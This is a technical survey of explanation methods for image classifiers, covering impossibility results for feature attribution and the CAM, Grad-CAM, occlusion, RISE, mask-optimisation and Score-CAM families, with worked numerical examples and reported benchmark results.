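People usually use an attribution to learn how the model would behave if the input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear methods cannot guarantee an answer. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method must give each feature the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

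The theorem concerns the model's output when one feature changes by at most $\delta$ from its current value. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range and that the class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour under consideration, the class must include functions that behave that way inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

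Four functions of a single feature are enough to show the idea of the proof. The feature's value is 2, the baseline is 0, and completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(2)-f(0)$:

| Function | Behaviour near $x=2$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(x,1)$ | flat | 1 |
| $x/2$ | rising | 1 |
| $2x$ up to $x=1$, then $3-x$ | falling | 1 |
| 1 everywhere | flat | 0 |

A feature can have an attribution of 1 whether the score rises, falls or stays the same as the feature increases. If the score stays the same, the attribution can be either 1 or 0. The argument extends by linearity to models with many features, since one feature's term in a sum can be any of these functions.

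Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one that has both. If someone uses attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has, the success rates they can guarantee for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves with 1/2 for each.

This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the misleading functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the functions $ax^n-x$ with a random coefficient $a$ and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope differ in sign at least a quarter of the time.

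They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They tested whether the attributions could predict which way the output would change and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

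Each test in the image experiments used ten features, each a single pixel. People usually read a heatmap by region, so these results are weak evidence about whether a bright region matters. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail on a highly non-linear model, and offers a proof that attributions already fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. But although Bilodeau and colleagues need a rich class of models, the individual counterexamples can also be simple, and the functions in the table above have at most two linear pieces. To get around its own result, *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing the score to groups of features.

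The usual methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The gradient also reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature affects the output. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ it is correctly 0, because a small change in $x$ leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 because it compares the photograph with one that has no water ($x=0$).

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To test whether a watermark affects a classifier, they alter its pixels at random many times and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen threshold. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, and if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, each query lowers the chance of missing a real one. In their example, the pixels vary by 5 per cent and the threshold is 1 per cent. Their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of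 detection after five queries for one pixel, but ten pixels together need about 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries. Testing the copyright tag from the horse photographs took only one, with the tag pasted into a picture of a car.

### Hidden choices and their failures

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures to five choices that users of a heatmap rarely see:

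| Choice | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| What the absence of a feature means | Unnatural inputs when features are correlated |
| Baseline | Different attributions for the same prediction; hidden pixels |
| Path from baseline to input | A different division of the same total; saturation if the method evaluates only the endpoint |
| Distribution of random changes | Unnatural inputs and results that vary between runs |
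| Rule for passing relevance backwards | For some rules, maps that barely depend on the network's weights |

The survey concludes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share these choices. The maps of the black hull, for example, are opposite because their baselines differ, not because they give different accounts of how the classifier works.

It is less reliable on the impossibility theorem, which it describes as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the resulting numbers do not guarantee correct conclusions about the model's behaviour. Reporting the baseline makes a map easier to interpret but does not remove this limit, because the theorem already assumes that the user knows it.

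## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM, 2015–2018

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad correct the gradient but still assign a separate value to each pixel. Class activation maps instead use the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image on a coarse grid. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that in some networks the class score is an exact sum of contributions from each location on this grid.

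### A class score as a sum over locations

The method requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. In the formula for its logit, the sum over channels and the sum over cells can change places:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}+b_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}+b_c,\qquad M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Its mean plus the bias equals the logit. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected classification, and they wrote the pooling step as a sum, so the values in their map add up to the logit.

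Suppose the last layer has two channels with 2 × 2 feature maps:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Their means are 1 and 0.5. If the class "boat" has weights 1 and 2 and no bias, its logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The class activation map is

$$M^{\text{boat}}=1\cdot A^1+2\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean of the class activation map's four cells is 2, the same as the logit. The second channel is half as active as the first but has twice the weight, so the two corners contribute equally.

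Another class weights the same feature maps differently. If "aeroplane" has weights 2 and 0, its logit is also 2, but its map has an 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues show this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

A CAM is a contribution map whose values add up to the class score, measured against a baseline of no activation in the last convolutional layer. It divides the score among that layer's cells but cannot show which pixels in a cell's patch of the photograph produced the activation.

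To use CAM on networks that end in fully connected layers, Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a convolutional layer and global average pooling, then trained the modified network further. This raised VGGnet's top-1 classification error from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9. The resulting map explains the modified network, which may rely on different evidence from the original.

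Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum. On the ImageNet validation images, the altered VGGnet had a top-5 localisation error of 45.1 per cent, against 51.5 per cent for gradient maps on the original VGGnet. Their best network, an altered GoogLeNet, had an error of 42.9 per cent on the test images, compared with 46.4 per cent for Simonyan and colleagues. A rule for choosing several boxes per class, which had helped on the validation images, reduced the altered GoogLeNet's test error to 37.1 per cent. Among networks trained on annotated boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2 per cent and GoogLeNet, the fairer comparison, had 26.7 per cent.

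How well class activation maps locate objects depends partly on the pooling. Maxime Oquab and colleagues had earlier used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation of each feature map and could locate a point on an object. Zhou and colleagues argued that averaging encourages a network to respond to the whole object, because every inactive cell lowers the mean. Results from two versions of GoogLeNet support this argument. The two classified about equally well, but the top-5 localisation error was 43.0 per cent with average pooling and 45.3 per cent with max pooling.

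### Gradients in place of learned weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special architecture. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of a feature map and uses the average as the channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

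The symbol $\alpha_k^c$ distinguishes this channel weight from the learned weight $w_k^c$.

In the two-channel example, global average pooling gives each cell of feature map $k$ the derivative $w_k^c/4$. That is 1/4 everywhere in $A^1$ and 1/2 everywhere in $A^2$, so averaging changes nothing, and the map is

$$L^{\text{boat}}=\tfrac14A^1+\tfrac12A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the CAM divided by 4, the number of cells. Its values now add up to the logit of 2.

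The same holds for any network in which the chosen layer feeds directly into global average pooling and a single linear layer, provided one differentiates the logit. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM then equals the CAM divided by $Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor. The final maps then match if the CAM has no negative cells, which the ReLU would set to zero.

If more layers follow the chosen one, the derivatives can vary between cells and between images. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight in this case as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network. Computing it involves treating the remaining layers as linear around the input image and averaging each channel's derivatives. Later work identified this averaging as a source of errors.

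The condition about the logit matters in practice, because Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that differentiate the probability instead. Suppose "boat" and "aeroplane" are the only two classes in the example. Both logits are 2, so both probabilities are 1/2. The derivative of the boat probability is −1/16 in every cell of $A^1$ and 1/8 in every cell of $A^2$. After the ReLU, the map is

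$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left corner supplies half of the boat logit but no longer appears in this map, because it contributes even more to the "aeroplane" logit. Both this map and the logit map are called Grad-CAM.

### What the ReLU removes

If the class weights are 1 and −1, the second channel counts against the class. The logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the two steps of Grad-CAM give

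$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right corner lowers the score, but in the final map it looks the same as the two empty corners. The map now adds up to 1 instead of 0.5, so the conservation rule no longer holds. A network that ignored the second channel would produce the same map.

The ReLU acts on the sum over channels, so negative evidence disappears from a Grad-CAM map only where it outweighs the positive evidence in the same cell. If the second channel's activation of 2 were in the top left corner, that cell's value would be (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, and it would be fainter but still visible.

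Selvaraju and colleagues also reversed the sign of the gradients to find regions that count against a class. In the example, this gives 0.5 in the bottom right corner, where the ReLU had discarded a negative value, and zeros elsewhere.

Selvaraju et al. justified the ReLU in Grad-CAM by saying that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the photograph. When they left it out, the top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. The size of this increase is puzzling, because their boxes enclose only values above 15 per cent of the maximum, which already excludes negative cells. Rescaling is one possible cause. If the values 4, 0 and −2 are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the cells at 0 move to 1/3, which is above the threshold, and the box grows to include them.

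Selvaraju and colleagues also tested a variant that took the absolute value of each derivative before averaging. Its localisation error, 58.19 per cent, was slightly lower than that of standard Grad-CAM, although it treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. They kept the signs because the maps looked somewhat worse without them and because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so confusing classes hardly increases the error on them.

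### From a coarse grid to the photograph

A Grad-CAM map has the same height and width as the chosen layer's feature maps. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell of a 7 × 7 map corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, and each cell of a 14 × 14 map to a 16 × 16 pixel square. Programs usually enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells.

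Enlarging a map smooths its outlines but adds no information about the network. When the boat map with 4 in two opposite corners is enlarged, the centre of the picture gets the value 2, the average of all four cells. The heatmap then shows a bright band between the corners, although the layer has no cell there. Coarse grids also miss narrow objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 × 14 maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the maps did not highlight thin bicycles.

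Rescaling also affects how a map should be interpreted. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16, the 16-layer version of VGGnet, gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They interpreted this as robustness. The result also shows that a clear heatmap doesn't imply a high probability for the class, because scaling each map to its own maximum hides how weak the evidence is.

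Earlier convolutional layers have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one because its channels respond to whole parts of objects and still keep their positions, which fully connected layers lose. In AlexNet and VGG-16, maps from earlier layers located the object progressively less well. In a ResNet with 200 layers, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, with larger changes where the network shrinks its grid, and maps from early stages failed to find the right class. Zhou and colleagues had obtained a finer grid by removing GoogLeNet's final convolutional layers. The modified network's 14 × 14 maps had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0 per cent, against 49.3 for the original's 7 × 7 maps, even though the original classified better.

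To add detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the image from guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the result shows the animal's stripes, ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues take the stripes as a sign of why the network chose this kind of cat. But they also note that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same image for every class. The class information in the product therefore comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM. A stripe can be bright because it has strong edges and lies in the region Grad-CAM highlights, whether or not the network relies on it to predict "tiger cat".

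### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on the ImageNet validation images, with errors in per cent:

| Method | Network | Top-1 localisation | Top-5 localisation | Top-1 classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP | VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM | VGG-16, altered | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

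On the same network, Grad-CAM clearly beat the gradient maps and c-MWP, which traces a class back through the network using probabilities. Grad-CAM also had a slightly lower top-1 error than CAM. This lead comes from the better classifier, since a top-1 answer needs both the right label and a good box, and the unaltered VGG-16 that Grad-CAM uses gets more labels right than the altered version CAM needs. Among correctly labelled images, Grad-CAM found a good box for 62.5 per cent and CAM for 64.3 per cent. The lower error is still an advantage for anyone who wants to keep the unaltered classifier.

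The Grad-CAM paper also used the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map lies on the named object. In the paper's stricter version, a method receives the network's five most probable classes and has to reject those absent from the image by giving them maps with a low maximum. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and c-MWP 60.30 per cent.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing each map with an occlusion map, which records how much the score changes when a patch covers part of the image. Over 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.208 for CAM and 0.220 for c-MWP. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all earlier methods. The ranking gives this conclusion limited support, because a correlation of about 0.25 is weak and the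 occlusion map depends on the size and colour of the patch.

In the first of two human studies, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. They chose PASCAL VOC images with exactly two kinds of object and used four methods to make maps for 90 combinations of image and class. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected nine answers for each image. The workers named the right class in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Multiplying the deconvnet's pictures by Grad-CAM also raised accuracy, from 53.33 to 61.23 per cent. Guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, so Grad-CAM raised accuracy from roughly chance level to modestly above it.

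In the second study, on trust, 54 participants saw maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 for images that both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 is more accurate on PASCAL VOC, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. The participants preferred VGG-16 by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference was present without Grad-CAM. The study also compared only one pair of networks, so participants may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked tidier, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

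A smaller experiment is more convincing evidence that Grad-CAM is useful in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Its accuracy was only 82 per cent on a more balanced test set, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent and the maps highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the imbalance, but not that the network relied on it.

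### Grad-CAM++ and other ways to weight the gradients

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole feature map, which can make small objects appear too faint. Suppose a photograph contains a large boat, which activates one channel in 49 of the 196 cells of a 14 × 14 grid, and a small boat, which activates another channel in 4 cells. If the activation and the derivative are both 1 in these cells and 0 elsewhere, the channel weights are 49/196 = 0.25 and 4/196 = 0.02. The small boat therefore appears about twelve times fainter, although each of its cells affects the class score just as much.

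Grad-CAM++, which followed in 2018, was designed for photographs with several instances of an object. It replaces the plain average by a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\beta^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),\qquad \beta^{kc}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

Implementations compute this simplified form without a constant factor, and set $\beta$ to zero where the derivative is zero. For the two boats, $\beta$ is 1/51 and 1/6. The channel weights become 49/51 = 0.96 and 4/6 = 0.67, so the small boat is almost as bright as the large one.

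Lerma and Lucas showed that real networks rarely behave like this example. They computed $\beta$ for 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The second term in the denominator was usually tiny compared with 2, so $\beta$ stayed close to 1/2. In one photograph, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. If $\beta$ is constant, the channel weight is the sum of the positive derivatives times a factor that rescaling removes, so the correction for small objects disappears. In rare cases the denominator came close to zero, and $\beta$ fell below minus one million.

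Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of $\beta$. It starts from a system with far more unknowns than equations, then differentiates both sides as if the unknowns were constants. They compare this to solving $\alpha x=x^2$ by differentiating to get $\alpha=2x$, when the answer is $\alpha=x$.

Other researchers had reported better results for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas attribute the improvement to Grad-CAM++ using only positive derivatives, since its results in the original experiments were much worse without that restriction. In their own tests, Grad-CAM with the same restriction usually did about as well as Grad-CAM++.

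This restriction makes the map less faithful to the model. If two channels with class weights of 1 and −1 are both active in the same cell, Grad-CAM subtracts the second channel, but the positive version ignores it, so the cell looks brighter than the evidence justifies. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that Grad-CAM++ and several similar methods are based on a confusion between locating objects and explaining a model. Cai has an interest in this criticism because the paper proposes a competing method, but the two-channel example supports it.

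Two later variants combine gradients and activations differently. XGrad-CAM, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), averages the derivatives with more weight on the cells where the channel is active, to satisfy axioms of sensitivity and conservation as closely as possible. *LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, skips the average and multiplies each activation by its own derivative when the derivative is positive. This yields usable maps from earlier layers, which can be merged with the coarse map from the final layer.

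### Why Grad-CAM became the default

Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and one backward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer. Integrated gradients needs many such passes. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which replace gradients with measured changes in the output, need a separate run for every channel, which means 2,048 runs for the last layer of ResNet-50. Cai cites this amount of computation as an obstacle to using them on large datasets.

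Grad-CAM also works on an existing network without changing or retraining it. A hospital that has validated a classifier can compute Grad-CAM maps for that classifier, whereas CAM might require a retrained version that has different accuracy and possibly relies on different evidence.

Grad-CAM maps differ visibly between classes, unlike those from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet. The method can explain any differentiable output, not just a class score, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the map highlighted the lower part for the answer "red" and the cap for "yellow". Eshghi and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity, its separation of classes and this range of uses, but list coarse maps and saturated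 gradients as remaining weaknesses.

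## Occlusion, learned masks and Score-CAM, 2013–2020

A gradient predicts how a small change to an image would affect the class score. The alternative is to change part of the image, run the network again and measure the difference in the score. This avoids the saturation problem, because covering all the water in a photo of a boat lowers the boat score even if the gradient there is zero.

### Sliding squares and random masks

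In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability is low where the square covers something the classifier depends on. They also recorded the most probable label. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label was "Pomeranian" at most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

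Their other examples show that a strong activation in the last convolutional layer is weak evidence of influence on the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in that layer, the fifth, responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, although the correct class depended on a dog.

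Occluding an image with one square at a time misses redundant evidence. Suppose a photograph contains two boats and either alone is enough for a score of 1. Covering one boat at a time never lowers the score, so neither appears in the occlusion map.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many regions at once, in random combinations. Their method gives pixel $u$ the average class probability over all masked images in which that pixel is visible. With $N$ random masks $m^{(n)}$, the estimate is a weighted average of the masks:

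$$R_u\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_u]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P_c\big(x\odot m^{(n)}\big)\,m^{(n)}_u$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose the photograph consists of the two boats and the sky, and each of these three regions is visible with probability 1/2. Each boat gets a value of 1, because the score is 1 whenever either boat is visible. The sky gets 0.75, because at least one boat is visible in three of the four combinations. RISE gives both boats the highest value, but the value of the irrelevant sky is also far from zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

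To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, smoothly enlarge the grid to the size of the image and shift it by a random distance. Switching every pixel separately would allow $2^{50{,}176}$ masks for a 224 × 224 image, far too many to sample well, and could make the network respond erratically. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that interpreting a pixel's importance as an average over images in which it is visible therefore ignores the enlargement.

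RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the weights and gradients are inaccessible. In one example, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some maps were still noisy, especially where objects differed in size.

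### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for a single informative mask instead of averaging thousands of random ones. Their mask $m$ keeps a pixel where its value is 1 and replaces it where its value is 0. The replacement is a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the photograph. If $\tilde x(m)$ is the resulting image, the basic objective is

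$$\min_m\;\lambda\sum_u(1-m_u)+P_c\big(\tilde x(m)\big)$$

The second term rewards a low probability for the class. Without the first term, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each deleted pixel, the optimiser could delete the whole image. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, deleting another 100 pixels adds 0.1 to the objective, so the deletion is an improvement only if the probability falls by more than 0.1.

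Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the optimiser pays for each pixel it keeps and tries to hold the probability up:

$$\min_m\;\lambda\sum_u m_u-P_c\big(\tilde x(m)\big)$$

The deletion game looks for the smallest destroying region and the preservation game for the smallest sufficient region.

The optimiser can also lower the probability without hiding the object. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. Another left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky. Both exploit a weakness of the network that photographs rarely trigger. This happened more easily when masked pixels were replaced with a constant colour or noise than when they were blurred, because constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts.

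To discourage such artefacts, they added a smoothness penalty and small random shifts $\tau$ of the photograph:

$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m_u\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[P_c\big(\tilde x_\tau(m)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\nabla m_u$ is the difference between neighbouring mask values. With $\beta=3$, which Fong and Vedaldi used, a jump from 0 to 1 in one step adds $1^3=1$ to the penalty, while four steps of 0.25 add only $4\times0.25^3=0.0625$. The penalty is therefore much smaller for gradual edges than for fine patterns. The random shifts penalise a mask that works only in one exact position.

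The search starts from a blurred circle in the centre, just large enough to suppress the class almost completely. In each of 300 iterations, the program enlarges a 28 × 28 mask to the size of the image, smooths it, applies it to a slightly shifted photograph and runs the network. It then uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the objective with respect to every mask value, and adjusts the mask. The method still relies on gradients, but it recomputes them as the image changes.

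One can check such a mask by blurring parts of the photograph. For a truck, c-MWP highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it sharply. For "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar. After looking at some of the training images, Fong and Vedaldi thought that more of them contained spoons than jars.

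The masks did less well at locating objects. In the pointing game on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they scored 37.5 per cent, against 41.1 for Grad-CAM and 45.4 for a sliding blurred circle. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected a high score, because the smallest region that matters may be only part of the object or lie outside it. They also found that the penalties made the method miss very small objects.

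### Fixing the area in advance

The penalties create a problem of interpretation. Different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give different masks, and nothing determines how much probability a given amount of area or smoothness is worth. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fixed the area and optimised only the score:

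$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M,\;\sum_u m_u=a|\Omega|}S_c\big(\tilde x(m)\big)$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the fraction to keep, and $\mathcal M$ is a set of smooth masks. They computed masks for six areas between 5 and 80 per cent, blurred the rest of the image, and chose the smallest mask that scored at least as high as the whole photograph.

To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with an ideal list of zeros followed by ones. Suppose a mask has four values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and should keep half the image. The sorted list is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), the ideal is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the squared differences add up to 0.22. A large weight on this sum pushes the mask towards the right area and values of 0 and 1. The weight no longer sets a trade-off between area and score, because the constraint should hold almost exactly.

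Ordinary smoothing would partly undo this by lowering isolated values of 1. Fong and colleagues instead let each value spread to its neighbours, with strength that decreases with distance, and take the maximum at every pixel (in practice, a smooth approximation of the maximum). A value of 1 then stays at 1, and the mask's edge cannot be steeper than the spreading function.

Fong and colleagues infer that no smaller mask could produce an equally high score. This holds only for smooth masks with the chosen blur, and only if the optimiser has found the best one, which gradient descent does not guarantee. They also test only six mask areas, so a smaller mask with an area between two of these could score as high.

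Comparing masks of different areas is still informative. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole image. For 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score rose consistently with mask size among masks smaller than the chosen area. The method required much more computation than Grad-CAM but did not consistently improve localisation. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, it scored 88.0 per cent against Grad-CAM's 86.6 with VGG-16, but 88.9 against 90.4 with ResNet-50.

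### Training a network to draw the masks

Optimising a new mask for every image is slow, so Dabkowski and Gal, in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to produce the mask directly. They trained a separate mask network for each of three classifiers, each on 250,000 ImageNet images. The masks for AlexNet were somewhat larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, possibly because a weaker classifier needs more evidence.

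A trained mask generator may also learn where objects usually are, regardless of what the classifier uses. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) found that a simple, well-tuned generator outperformed many designs that were more complex. With only ten training examples per class, its localisation error rose by 0.7 points. Its performance depended most on using both the kept and the removed parts of the image in the objective, and on training the classifier together with the generator. Joint training changes the classifier, so the result is no longer a post-hoc explanation of the original.

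### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Score-CAM, introduced by Wang, Wang and colleagues in 2020, uses the network's own feature maps as masks. They wanted to avoid channel weights based on gradients, which can be noisy or vanish through saturation. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight covered an animal's head, but masking the image with it raised the class score less than masking with either of two other maps.

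Their method enlarges feature map $A^k$ to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. If $H^k$ is the result, the channel's score is

$$C_k=S_c(x\odot H^k)-S_c(x_b),$$

where $x_b$ is a baseline image of zeros. The paper's algorithm then applies softmax across the channels and adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp C_k}{\sum_j\exp C_j},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

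In this version, subtracting the same baseline logit from every channel's score does not change the weights. The weights are also always positive, so a channel that counts against the class still brightens the map slightly, whereas Grad-CAM would subtract it. If the feature maps also contain no negative values, the final ReLU does nothing.

Wang and colleagues used each method's map to mask 2,000 ImageNet images, removing half the pixels entirely. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5 per cent for Score-CAM, 47.0 for RISE and 47.8 for Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that Score-CAM finds regions that preserve the prediction, although it has an advantage because it chooses its weights by a very similar test. In a separate test on 500 images, Score-CAM placed 63.7 per cent of its map's total brightness inside the object's bounding box, against 48.1 for Grad-CAM.

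Ablation-CAM, another method from 2020, changes the feature maps instead of the image. It sets one feature map to zero and uses the relative loss of score as the channel weight:

$$w_k=\frac{S_c-S_c^{(k\to0)}}{S_c}$$

The weight is negative if removing the channel raises a positive score, so this method can represent evidence against a class. But the lost score already depends on how active the channel was, and the method then multiplies it by the activations again. In the earlier two-channel example, where the boat weights were 1 and 2, removing either channel lowers the logit from 2 to 1. Both Ablation-CAM weights are therefore 1/2, and the map is

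$$\tfrac12A^1+\tfrac12A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two corners contribute equally to the logit, as the CAM correctly indicates, but Ablation-CAM makes one twice as bright as the other.

The methods differ greatly in the number of times they run the network for each image:

| Method | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, with a backward pass |
| Sliding square of 64 × 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 |
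| RISE | 4,000 for VGG-16; 8,000 for ResNet-50 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300, with backward passes |
| Extremal perturbations, six areas | 9,600, with backward passes |
| Score-CAM, last convolutional layer | 512 for VGG-16; 2,048 for ResNet-50 |

The Score-CAM figures include one masked image per channel but not the initial run that produces the feature maps. Ablation-CAM tests the same number of channels, but it can reuse stored feature maps and rerun only the layers after them.

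### Images the network has never seen

Almost none of these masked images resemble the photographs the network was trained on. The score may fall because the mask removed evidence, or because the network responds unpredictably to grey patches and artificial edges. A high score can also mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues note that revealing an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to output "balloon".

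Blurring is the most common way to hide part of an image without creating sharp edges or implausible colours, but it removes less information than filling the region with a constant value. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings and from what remains visible through the blur. They therefore used constant values when testing how quickly removing pixels lowers the class probability.

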